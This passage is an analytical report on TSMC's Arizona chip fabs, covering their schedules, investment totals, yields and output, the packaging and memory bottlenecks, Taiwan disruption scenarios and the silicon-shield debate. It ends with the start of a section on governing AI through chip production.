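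Builders finished the second fab in 2025, about two years before it is due to sell chips. Engineers must install the machines and adjust them until the line makes good dies consistently, and customers then test their own designs on it. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that qualifying the lines can take up to a year after installation. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected the machines in the fourth quarter of 2026. In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed that installation was under way and said volume production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, as 张雅琦 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*. That schedule leaves little slack for qualifying the lines.

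The second fab matters for AI because Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to 3 nm. Until that fab opens, the Phoenix site can make dies for Blackwell but not for Rubin.

TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025 (Evertiq, 2025). Chen expects machines to arrive there in September 2027. If the third fab then takes as long as the second, it could start production in late 2028. It may take longer because N2 uses a new type of transistor, and TSMC promises production only "by the end of the decade". AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC processors on the 2 nm process in Phoenix but has given no date.

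In January 2026, Wei said on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was still applying for permits for its fourth fab. By April it had started early construction, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The fifth fab is the first on a second campus, on land that TSMC bought around the start of the year. GeekRadar notes that the new campus adds A14, the generation after N2 and A16, to the Arizona roadmap.

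TSMC may also build outside Arizona. Wei said in October that a team was assessing Texas. He also said TSMC was in talks about using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk, and insisted that TSMC would have to run any such factory itself.

### $265 billion or $365 billion

At the ceremony on December 4, President Trump put TSMC's investment in Arizona at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters that the figure was still $265 billion. The White House nevertheless repeated the higher number in a release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

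TSMC started with a $12 billion plan in 2020 and raised it to about $40 billion for two fabs in 2022, then to $65 billion for three. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The $365 billion figure most likely counts July's pledge twice. Some press coverage of the ceremony, including Stimson's, also presented the $100 billion as new. TSMC's figure is the one to use because TSMC is making the investment.

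It is less clear what the $265 billion total will pay for. The Commerce Department counts 12 facilities: the six fabs already planned, two packaging plants, and four facilities from the July pledge. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes all four new facilities as fabs. But on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), when an analyst asked whether his "four or more" included packaging plants, Wei said yes. So there will probably be fewer than four new wafer fabs, unless TSMC builds more facilities than it has indicated.

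Two analysts asked for a timetable on the same call, and Wei answered that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC expects to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on capital projects worldwide in 2026. At that rate, $265 billion is more than four years of the company's entire capital budget, most of which goes to Taiwan. Construction will almost certainly run well into the 2030s, and a fall in demand for AI chips could delay or shrink the later phases.

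### Yield, delays and staff

TSMC has long said that the first fab's yields match those in Taiwan, and City of Phoenix calls them "comparable". *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, an online facility profile, gives a yield of 92%. That sounds far better than the 50 to 85% that Epoch AI considers typical at advanced nodes, but a yield means little without the size of the die. A simple model relates the two:

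Y = e^(−DA)

Y is the yield, D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter, and A is the area of the die. Suppose that the 92% refers to a phone chip of 1 cm². Then D is about 0.083. For an accelerator die of 8 cm² made on the same line:

Y = e^(−0.083 × 8) ≈ 0.51

The same fab, with the same defect rate, would have a yield of 92% for phone chips and 51% for accelerator dies. Nvidia's actual yield is higher because it designs spare circuits into each die and switches off the faulty ones. So the 92% figure may well be accurate, but it is a poor guide to the yield for AI chips. The claim that Phoenix matches Taiwan is more useful because it compares yields for similar chips, although it comes from the company and its host city.

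The fab's accounts support the claim. 何 reports that the fab first made a profit in the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue passed NT$40 billion (about $1.25 billion) and its profit was a little under NT$19 billion. A fab that scrapped a large share of its wafers would be unlikely to keep almost half its revenue as profit. However, grants and tax credits may have increased that profit. The company's finance chief also still expects the overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years, as more of them start up.

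The delays were smaller than they once looked. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) scheduled N4 production for 2024 and 3 nm production for 2026. The following year it postponed the first fab to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. The fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, in line with the 2022 schedule. The second fab slipped further, to 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that TSMC had since moved it forward to the second half of 2027, about a year behind the 2022 plan. Demand from American customers seems to be a large part of why TSMC recovered the lost time.

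Staffing is the weaker point. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine, reports that over 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went there on three-year postings that are close to ending. If most of them are among the 3,500, they make up more than a quarter of the staff, and probably a larger share of those who know how to fix a process when it goes wrong. TSMC can extend some postings and send new people, but it also needs experienced engineers for its new fabs in Taiwan. TSMC expects the first three Arizona fabs to need 6,000 employees, according to its web page on the site. The White House's promise of more than 100,000 direct jobs is hard to reconcile with that number, unless the promise includes many construction workers.

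### How many wafers, and how many accelerators

TSMC does not publish the first fab's output. Wikipedia's *TSMC Arizona* article gives a starting output of 10,000 wafers a month and a planned output of 30,000. At the end of 2025, *Intel's Fab 52 Surpasses TSMC Arizona in Size and Output* (2025), a short blog report, put the fab's output at about 20,000 wafers a month.

These are weak sources, but the fab's revenue offers a check. At Epoch AI's median price of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer:

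$1.25 billion / $18,500 ≈ 67,600 wafers a quarter, or 22,500 a month

If customers pay 20% more for wafers from Arizona, the top of the range that AMD's Lisa Su gave, the result falls to about 18,800. At 20,000 wafers a month, Phoenix would make about a tenth of the 576,000 N5-family wafers in Epoch's quarterly estimate of TSMC's output. Revenue gives a similar share, since the fab brings in a bit over 3% of TSMC's total revenue and the N5 family brings in 33% of the company's wafer revenue. A figure of 20,000 wafers a month therefore seems reasonable for mid-2026, give or take a few thousand.

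At 22 accelerators per wafer, the earlier result for a 70% yield, the fab's whole output would supply:

20,000 × 12 × 22 ≈ 5.3 million accelerators a year

At yields between 50% and 85%, the factory could make between 3.8 million and 6.5 million accelerators, but most of its wafers probably go to other products.

Apple's order shows why. A wafer holds about 640 phone chips of 100 mm² or about 1,320 of 50 mm², according to the formula for dies per wafer. Apple has not published the mix, but if the average size lies between those two and 90% of the dies work, 100 million chips need 84,000 to 174,000 wafers. That is 7,000 to 14,500 a month, or between a third and three-quarters of the fab's output. The remaining wafers would be enough for 1.5 million to 3.4 million accelerators a year, which Nvidia has to share with AMD and others. If AI chips instead took only 11% of the wafers in Phoenix,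 which is Epoch's estimate for leading-edge fabs worldwide, there would be enough for about 580,000 accelerators a year. The true figure, which Nvidia and TSMC know but have not published, probably lies in between.

TSMC could change this mix because Apple's and Nvidia's chips use closely related processes. In a shortage, the fab could make more accelerator dies and fewer phone chips once the customers' designs had passed their tests there. But more dies alone would not be enough to produce more finished accelerators.

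### Packaging

According to 何, some AI chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging because TSMC's advanced packaging capacity is concentrated there. A Blackwell die from Phoenix therefore crosses the Pacific to be packaged into an accelerator, then crosses it again to reach an American data center, often after a stop at a server factory in another country.

Flying wafers out for packaging costs little compared with their value. A wafer weighs about 130 grams and is worth $18,500 or more, and the flight adds only a few days to the roughly eight weeks that packaging and testing take. 何 lists lower logistics costs among TSMC's reasons for packaging in Arizona, but freight savings can only be a small part of the reason. TSMC has a greater need for more packaging capacity. Wei told analysts in July that the company's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth",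 and he welcomed competitors that could take on some of the work.

TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants in Phoenix under its earlier investment, and probably more under the July pledge. It began early construction of the first plant in 2026 but has not announced when the plant will open or which kinds of packaging it will do first.

Amkor, an American company that packages chips for other firms, may be ready sooner. In October 2025 it broke ground on a $7 billion campus in Peoria, near TSMC's site, expecting to finish the first building in mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028. A year before the groundbreaking, TSMC had agreed to buy packaging services from Amkor in Arizona, including CoWoS, for customers of the Phoenix fabs. Even if Amkor keeps to its schedule, the Phoenix fabs will have made AI dies for years before anyone nearby can package them in volume.

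Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, using EMIB and other methods, and offers to package dies that other companies made. An accelerator designer could in principle send dies made in Phoenix there instead of to Taiwan, but it would have to redesign the package first, so the option helps future products more than Blackwell.

The first American packaging plants will still import some of what they use. Japanese and Taiwanese companies make most of the high-end substrates.

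### Memory

Packaging in Arizona cannot begin without HBM, and all three suppliers make it in Asia. SK hynix's packaging plant in Indiana is due to start mass production in the second half of 2029, but it will use memory dies from the company's fabs in South Korea.

Micron, though American, produces its HBM mainly in Japan and Taiwan. It is building two memory fabs in Idaho, and in late 2025 it expected the first wafers from them in mid-2027. That year it planned to start packaging HBM in the United States after the second Idaho fab. Micron could become the first company to both make and stack HBM dies in the country, but it has not committed to a date, and new memory fabs do not necessarily start with HBM.

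On present plans, factories in the United States could be making the logic dies, doing the packaging and stacking some of the memory by about the end of 2029. Accelerators whose memory dies are also made there will take longer, unless Micron moves faster than it has promised.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel's Fab 52, a leading-edge fab in nearby Chandler, can process about twice as many wafers a month as TSMC's first Arizona fab, according to TrendForce (2025), which also compares its capacity to that of TSMC's first two Phoenix fabs combined. Fab 52 uses Intel's 18A process, which is a generation or more ahead of N4. *Intel's Fab 52 Surpasses TSMC Arizona in Size and Output* claims that the fab already produces more than 40,000 wafers a month. The report appears to confuse capacity with output, since it also says Intel is still raising its yields, which are lower than TSMC's.

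Fab 52 adds little to the supply of AI accelerators. Its main product is Panther Lake, a family of laptop processors, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their accelerators for TSMC's processes. Moving a design to another foundry means redoing much of the physical layout and testing it on new wafers. Wei said in July that it takes about five years to choose a technology, prepare the capacity and reach volume production, so customers can't switch foundries as easily as they switch shops. He has good reason to exaggerate the difficulty, but Intel's lack of large outside customers suggests that he isn't exaggerating by much.

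Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, has also lacked orders. Samsung announced the fab in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024, but slowed the project because it had too few customers' orders to fill. In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract, running to 2033, for AI6, a chip meant mainly for Tesla's cars and robots. Samsung now plans to make 2 nm chips in Taylor and had aimed to open the fab in 2026. Taylor is now the clearest example of a non-TSMC fab in the United States with a large order for advanced AI chips, though few of those chips are likely to be used to train large models.

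### Arizona compared with Taiwan

According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Taiwan has more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity and 87% of its employees. Arizona makes roughly a tenth of the company's N5-family wafers and will make no N3 or N2 wafers until the second fab opens.

The second Arizona fab will probably hold less than 14% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity. *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* gives the fab an N3 capacity of 30,000 wafers a month and predicts a 25% share, which would require the rest of TSMC to have only 90,000. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity will reach about 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Adding the fab would raise that to 210,000, of which it would hold about 14%. TSMC is also adding two 3 nm fabs in Tainan, due in the first halves of 2027 and 2028, and one in Japan, which would reduce the Arizona fab's share further.

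TSMC's plans for the newest nodes are much more ambitious. It has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona once it completes the planned fabs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* covered the claim when the plan had six fabs, and the City of Phoenix repeated it in July 2026 alongside the additional $100 billion. The figure stayed at 30% despite the extra fabs, so either nobody updated it or TSMC's plans for Taiwan have grown just as fast.

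Whether 30% is realistic depends on how much TSMC builds in Taiwan, because Arizona needs 3/7 of Taiwan's capacity to make up 30% of the combined total.

| Taiwan's capacity at 2 nm and below, wafers a month | Arizona capacity needed for 30% |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 43,000 |
| 200,000 | 86,000 |
| 300,000 | 129,000 |

The first row is close to current capacity. *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (TechNode, 2026) gives that level for 2 nm, and Wei expects annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. That growth would bring Taiwan to at least the second row before Arizona makes its first N2 wafer.

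Arizona's target is too low to give the site 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below. Tom's Hardware reported a goal of at least 100,000 wafers a month for the whole site under the six-fab plan. Hitendra Chaturvedi, a supply chain professor at Arizona State University, gives the same number in *Arizona chip production lags behind global output as US trade deficit climbs* (Morrow, 2026), provided everything goes according to plan. If the N4 and N3 fabs account for half of this, 50,000 wafers a month remain for 2 nm and below. With 200,000 in Taiwan, Arizona would have 20% of the combined total. TSMC could still reach 30% with the fabs it pledged in July, but only if it builds them faster than it expands in Taiwan.

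Over the next several years, however, TSMC intends to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, with the overseas plants split between Arizona and other countries. The 30% figure is therefore best read as a long-term ambition for the 2030s.

Arizona also receives each process years after Taiwan. TSMC began making N3 chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before N3 production is due to start in Phoenix. It began making N2 chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in the last quarter of 2025, and if the third Arizona fab opens in 2029, the gap will be three to four years. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028, so the newest chips will probably still come from Taiwan when Phoenix starts making N2.

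## Whether new factories protect the supply of AI chips

If Taiwan stopped shipping now, almost none of the supply of AI accelerators would survive, because nearly all high-end packaging is done there. TSMC's Phoenix fab makes about a tenth of the company's N5-family wafers, but the chips still need packaging. The surviving share should rise by 2030, mostly because of new packaging plants.

### Resilience and the bottleneck rule

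The resilience of a supply chain consists of how much output survives a shock and how quickly the rest recovers. A fab that loses half its output for two months loses one month's production, while a fab that loses a tenth of its output for two years loses 2.4 months' production, despite the smaller initial drop.

Self-sufficiency is the share of its needs that a country produces at home, and a country with a high share can still have poor resilience. In 2021, a winter storm in Texas stopped production at a Samsung fab, which lost about 71,000 wafers worth $286 million to $357 million, according to *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023). TSMC's Phoenix fab would take more than three months to produce that many wafers. Diversification spreads production over several firms or places, which helps if they don't all fail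 together and if one can take over another's work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also separates resilience from complete self-sufficiency and stresses the practical ability to change suppliers. Chip designers mostly lack that ability because their products are tied to one foundry's process.

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and a package, so the step with the least surviving capacity limits the output:

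surviving output = min(wafers, memory, packaging)

Each term is the surviving capacity as a share of what accelerators needed before the shock. If 15% of wafer capacity, 5% of packaging and all of the memory survive, packaging limits output to 5% of its level before the shock. Doubling the surviving wafer capacity to 30% would not change output, while raising packaging to 15% would triple it. Bloomberg Economics (2026) notes that the industry calls a part that can stop a whole production line a "golden screw".

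Wafers are less of a constraint than this example suggests, because accelerators use only about 11% of leading-edge wafers, by Epoch AI's estimate, and fabs can reassign the rest to them. If 15% of all leading-edge capacity survived, ran the right processes and served only AI companies, it would cover 136% of what those companies needed before. Little packaging capacity could be reassigned this way, because the four big American designers already take about 87% of CoWoS capacity. If 5% of CoWoS capacity survived, it would cover less than 6% of their needs.

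### An earthquake

Chip factories in Arizona help most against shocks such as earthquakes, which are common in Taiwan. The Hudson Institute expects new factories outside Taiwan to reduce the effects of small disruptions such as earthquakes, fires and port delays, but to help little in a war.

Earthquakes make machines shut down and ruin some of the wafers inside them. Engineers then have to check and realign the equipment. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. A quake that badly damaged the company's complex in Tainan, where it makes most of its N5 and N3 wafers, would be worse. Some packaging plants elsewhere in Taiwan would probably survive, and TSMC could fly dies to them from Phoenix. It could also still send engineers and spare parts from Taiwan to Phoenix.

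The Phoenix site makes roughly 60,000 wafers a quarter, enough for about 1.3 million accelerators at a 70% yield if all other customers gave up their share. From late 2027 it could also replace some of the lost N3 wafers. If the quake hit the packaging plants instead, nobody could package the dies made in Phoenix, at least until the Arizona packaging plants open.

### A blockade

China could blockade Taiwan without attacking it, perhaps by announcing that its customs officers must inspect all shipments. A blockade would stop chips from leaving the island and fuel, chemicals and machine parts from entering. Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely and expects that one would end well before the full year it models. If the factories had stood idle during the blockade, exports could still take months to resume.

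A blockade of Taiwan would cut off both its wafers and its chip packaging. South Korea could still ship memory, and TSMC's Phoenix fab could still make dies. The Taiwanese engineers already in Arizona could stay, but TSMC could not replace them or send a specialist team when a process went wrong. Stocks of parts and chemicals from Taiwanese suppliers would run down. The fab's output would probably fall gradually rather than stop at once.

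| Date | Dies from Phoenix | High-end packaging in the US | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | N4 | Almost none for existing designs | Close to zero |
| End of 2027 | N4, first N3 | Amkor's first building finished but not in production | Close to zero |
| 2030 | N4, N3, perhaps N2 | Amkor and probably TSMC | A small share, limited by packaging |

The second fab will therefore add little protection against a blockade when it opens in 2027. The 15% and 5% in the earlier example are plausible for 2030, though the packaging plants' capacity is still uncertain. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, also think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

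Some of the weak points in the supply chain are small companies little known outside the industry. Taiwan is raising money to help such firms follow TSMC abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*. If they move, TSMC's Phoenix factories could run for longer without shipments from Taiwan.

### A war

A war could destroy Taiwan's fabs or close them for years. Bloomberg Economics describes damage from strikes on nearby military targets, cyberattacks on power and water supplies, and engineers unwilling to work under siege. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adds sabotage by Taiwan's government or TSMC's own employees, and the remote disabling of software the machines need. It also suggests that the risk of war alone could discourage investment in Taiwan.

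Memory might then replace packaging as the bottleneck. By 2030 Phoenix could have both dies and a way to package them, but most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still come from South Korea, whose ports and factories are close to the fighting. HBM is light enough to export by air, so closed ports alone would not stop shipments. If Korean production stopped, American plants would depend on whatever HBM Micron could make in Idaho.

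Recovery would be slow even with unlimited money. Even with Taiwanese engineers and suppliers, TSMC took about four years to go from buying land in Phoenix to volume production. As an illustration, if Taiwan's fabs held 150 EUV machines, replacing them would take almost four years of ASML's entire output. New engineers would also be hard to find, because TSMC recruits heavily from the chip programs it has launched at 17 Taiwanese universities, according to SemiAnalysis.

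### Estimates of the economic loss

The published estimates cover the whole economy and give no separate figure for AI. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned one from McKinsey in 2022 and kept it confidential until Mickle described it in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Rhodium Group estimated the losses from a blockade, and the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives Rhodium's total for industries that use chips.

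| Estimate from | Scenario | Loss in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | About $1.6 trillion for chip-using industries |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | World GDP 5.3%, US 3.2%, China 8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics | US-China war | World GDP 9.6% ($10.6 trillion), US 6.6%, China 11% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Loss of Taiwan's chips | US GDP 11%, China 16% |

Bloomberg Economics estimates Taiwan's share of chipmaking capacity at 62% for cutting-edge logic and 31% for less advanced chips. It applies the bottleneck rule to whole industries, so in its model a blockade cuts output of smartphones and similar products by 60% and of cars by 30%. It then adds the effects on other industries, such as lower metal sales to carmakers, as well as trade barriers and a financial shock. Where an industry loses both chips and export markets, it counts only the larger loss.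 In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, and production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%.

Rhodium counts only the annual economic activity directly at risk and leaves out knock-on effects, sanctions and military escalation, so its estimate is partial and deliberately conservative. McKinsey's estimate is harder to judge because its full method is not public. Its figure for the American loss from a chip cutoff alone is higher than Bloomberg's figure for a war, and it came from an industry seeking subsidies, at the encouragement of officials who wanted domestic fabs. Bloomberg's numbers are the better guide, although they too depend on how easily factories can substitute other chips. Bloomberg's estimate of the global loss in a war would exceed 15% if every chip-dependent production line stopped. Production of AI accelerators would come close to stopping completely.

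Ford (2023), in *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, treats domestic fabs as insurance. A rough calculation shows how much damage they would have to prevent to justify their subsidy. If a year-long blockade would cost 3.2% of American GDP, or about $1 trillion, and had a 10% chance of happening over the next decade, the expected loss would be $100 billion. The $39 billion CHIPS manufacturing fund would then pay for itself as insurance if the new fabs prevented 39% of the damage. If the chance were 30%, they would need to prevent only 13%.

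Both targets look ambitious for now. Mickle cites a forecast by SEMI, an industry association, that the United States will still account for only about 10% of world chip production in 2030, about the same share as in 2020. Brookings (2026) concludes that American efforts have changed the dependence on Taiwan only "at the margins", while demand for AI has increased that dependence.

### Installed chips and new chips

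AI chips already in data centers would keep working during a blockade. Companies could still run their AI models and train new ones, but with few new chips arriving, they would have to divide a nearly fixed amount of computing power between the two.

Stopping chip deliveries does damage by halting the growth of computing power. Suppose the stock had been doubling every year and deliveries stop completely. A year later, companies have one unit of computing power instead of two, or 50% of the expected level. If 5% of deliveries continue, they have 1.05 units, or 52.5% of that level. If the stock had instead been doubling every seven months, the rate in *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months*, it would have reached 3.3 units, and a complete cutoff would leave companies with 30% of the expected level.

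Ending the blockade would not close the gap. If the stock resumed doubling every year, it would reach two units instead of four at the end of the second year. To catch up, fabs would have to expand faster than originally planned while trying to restart.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would hurt the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, because the West would lose access to new chips. But the West would lose its lead gradually, because the United States starts with most of the world's high-end AI computing power. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has 74% and China about 15%. If the American stock stopped growing while China's doubled every year, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from about 4.9 to 2.5 in one year, and China would catch up after about 2.3 years. Yearly doubling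 is a generous assumption for China, which has no EUV machines and would lose its remaining imports of American-designed chips.

A long war is therefore far more dangerous to the American lead in AI than a blockade of a few months. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an invasion would delay very advanced AI by years if it came before companies had built enough hardware. Each year of construction makes it less likely that an invasion would come that early.

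### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips protects the island. The journalist Craig Addison named this idea the "silicon shield" in 2000. According to Asia Times, Addison argued that the United States would defend its supply of information technology as it had defended Kuwait's oil in 1991. A later version adds that China would not attack because its own economy needs Taiwanese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations describes both premises, and one could be wrong even if the other is right.

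In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China loses almost three times as large a share of GDP as the United States, which gives the Chinese premise some support. Ford still expects chips to matter little to Beijing, because China's interest in Taiwan is political and strategic. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) answers that China weighs its likely losses even when its motive is political. McKinney argues that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has held back because the losses from an invasion would be too great, and that losing the chips would add to them. The case that chips help deter an invasion is convincing, but nobody can measure how much they help.

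Export controls further reduce China's potential losses in a war because, as McKinney points out, China has fewer of the best AI chips to lose if it cannot buy them in peacetime. Experts interviewed for Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* generally considered the Chinese premise outdated.

Pham and Scholten defend a different version of this argument. Their study of trade and conflict found that dependence on goods with few suppliers deterred war, while the volume of trade mattered much less. TSMC needs Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, so an invader could not run captured fabs for long. The finding fits the chip industry, but few historical cases resemble Taiwan's. *A Discussion on Geopolitical Risk of Taiwan Semiconductor Industry* (2023) also warns that interdependence does not guarantee peace under either of the main theories of international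 relations.

Analysts have long argued over how to keep China from profiting from captured fabs. McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. A later Council on Foreign Relations article called destruction unnecessary because the fabs would stop working without American and allied technology. Defense Priorities also finds it implausible that China could keep them running. McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough solution eventually, as they did with older lithography machines. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely. McKinney thinks this strengthens deterrence but notes that the shutdown signal might not arrive if China cut Taiwan's fifteen undersea internet cables.

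Disabling the machines would still leave China some incentive to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China could gain in the AI race by denying Taiwan's chips to the United States, even if it captured nothing useful. On this view, the factories that are supposed to deter an attack also give China a reason for one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that computing power was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games, and led to the seizure of TSMC's factories. The games were about an AI race, so players had good reason to focus on chips. They show that the motive is plausible, but provide little evidence of how Chinese leaders would rank it against the risk of losing a war.

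Onshoring mainly affects the American premise of Taiwan's "silicon shield", that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs the island's chips. Pham and Scholten worry that a United States with enough chips of its own would be less willing to defend Taiwan, though they accept a TSMC fab in Arizona as a reasonable hedge. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues instead that onshoring gives Washington more reason to prevent a disruption in Taiwan, because TSMC's American production is tied to the island. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* also says that closer business ties could strengthen the shield.

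The second view is more convincing for the next few years. A Phoenix fab that needs Taiwanese packaging and engineers gives the United States little independence, so it does little to weaken the American interest in Taiwan. That could change in the 2030s if Arizona could meet essential needs alone. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that the transition may be dangerous, because China's chance to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan would shrink as the new plants opened, giving it a reason to act early. But Phoenix will not be able to replace Taiwan on any announced schedule, so that chance would shrink slowly, and an invasion would still carry military and economic risks.

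### Taiwan's rule on its newest process

Taiwan tries to preserve the shield by keeping TSMC's newest technology at home. The N-1 rule requires fabs abroad to be at least one process generation behind the most advanced fab in Taiwan. The rule's status has shifted several times. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* quotes Economics Minister Kuo Jyh-huei dismissing earlier limits as "old-time rules". But in March 2025 another minister confirmed that N-1 applied to TSMC's latest American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025).

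Taiwan's parliament then gave the government firmer legal powers. Heise's *Now official* explains that a new Article 22 lets officials attach conditions to foreign investments but left the details of N-1 for later. Officials can also reject or cancel an investment that threatens national security, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*, also from Tom's Hardware, reported that the government was considering a stricter rule, N-2, which would require a gap of two generations.

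TSMC's current schedule easily meets N-1, because Taiwan will have been making N2 chips for almost two years when the second Phoenix fab starts making N3 chips in 2027. That fab would meet N-2 only if officials counted A16 as a new generation after N2, and TSMC describes A16 as closely related to N2. The government's own example of N-2 is looser than the name suggests. A deputy minister said that TSMC could make 1.6 nm chips abroad after developing 1.2 nm or 1.4 nm chips at home, but 1.4 nm is only one generation ahead of 1.6 nm on TSMC's roadmap.

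The N-1 rule matters less for AI chips than for phone chips, because accelerators usually adopt new manufacturing processes later. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, uses a 3 nm process, although Taiwan already makes 2 nm chips. A strict N-2 rule, however, could delay production of current accelerators in Arizona.

### Stockpiles, allied fabs and spare packaging

Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that chips are much harder to stockpile or replace than oil. A company that switches to a different source of chips may have to change its software and recertify its products. Bloomberg Economics expects existing chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, while the 2022 industry report found that many of the largest American technology companies could operate for several months. The shorter estimate is more realistic for AI chips because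 buyers install them almost as soon as they arrive.

Ford recommends larger inventories and public stockpiles where private companies would hold too little. A reserve of a million finished accelerators would cost about $30 billion at $30,000 each, and the chips would sit idle while AI companies were short of computing power. Storing components would be cheaper. If an accelerator's logic dies cost $840 and its memory about 4.7 times as much, in line with Epoch AI's estimated shares, the parts for a million accelerators would cost about $4.8 billion. Nvidia could keep the reserve from becoming obsolete by using the oldest parts first and replacing them. But memory is sold out, so building the reserve would slow production now, and in a blockade the parts would be useless without packaging outside Taiwan.

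Fabs in allied countries can also help, but mostly over the longer term. Tom's Hardware's *Ongoing trade war has TSMC and Taiwan stuck* lists Intel's fab in Ireland among the few advanced sites outside Taiwan. Samsung has the most complete alternative, because it makes logic chips and HBM and offers advanced packaging. Its main plants are in South Korea, so they would be useful in a blockade of Taiwan but much less secure in a regional war. In either case, Nvidia would need a version of its chips for Samsung's process, which it could prepare and test in advance at considerable expense.

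Spare packaging capacity in the United States is the best value of these options. Packaging is the step that would limit output in a blockade, and Amkor's whole Arizona campus is expected to cost $7 billion, compared with the $65 billion that TSMC budgeted for its first three fabs. A packaging plant with spare capacity could also take over work after an earthquake.

It is hard to find someone to pay for idle machines. A company that buys this protection has higher costs than competitors that don't, while a company that goes without it can expect its competitors to be in trouble too if Taiwan's fabs stop. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey summed up this attitude when he spoke to Mickle: "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed." A government could pay packaging companies to keep some capacity in reserve, much as electricity grids pay for backup power plants. It would also need to ensure that Nvidia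 and other designers had qualified their products there before a crisis, because an untested line could take months to become useful.

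## How AI could be governed at the chip factory

Because AI chip production is concentrated, the supply is fragile but also easier to regulate. A government cannot inspect every office where people write AI software, but it could post inspectors at the few fabs, memory plants and packaging lines that every large AI project depends on. No country does this yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail how such inspections could be done, mostly as a way to check that countries keep to an agreement on AI.

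### The case for governing computing power

Sastry and colleagues start from the fact that the most capable AI models take enormous amounts of computing power to train. Since 2010, the amount used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, and companies keep paying for more because it reliably improves their models.

Sastry and colleagues then argue that governments must oversee the development of powerful models as well as their use. A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Thieves and hostile states won't report doing so. Overseeing development means tracking its inputs, which are computing power, data, algorithms and talented people. They rate each of these on four properties.

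| What goes into AI | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

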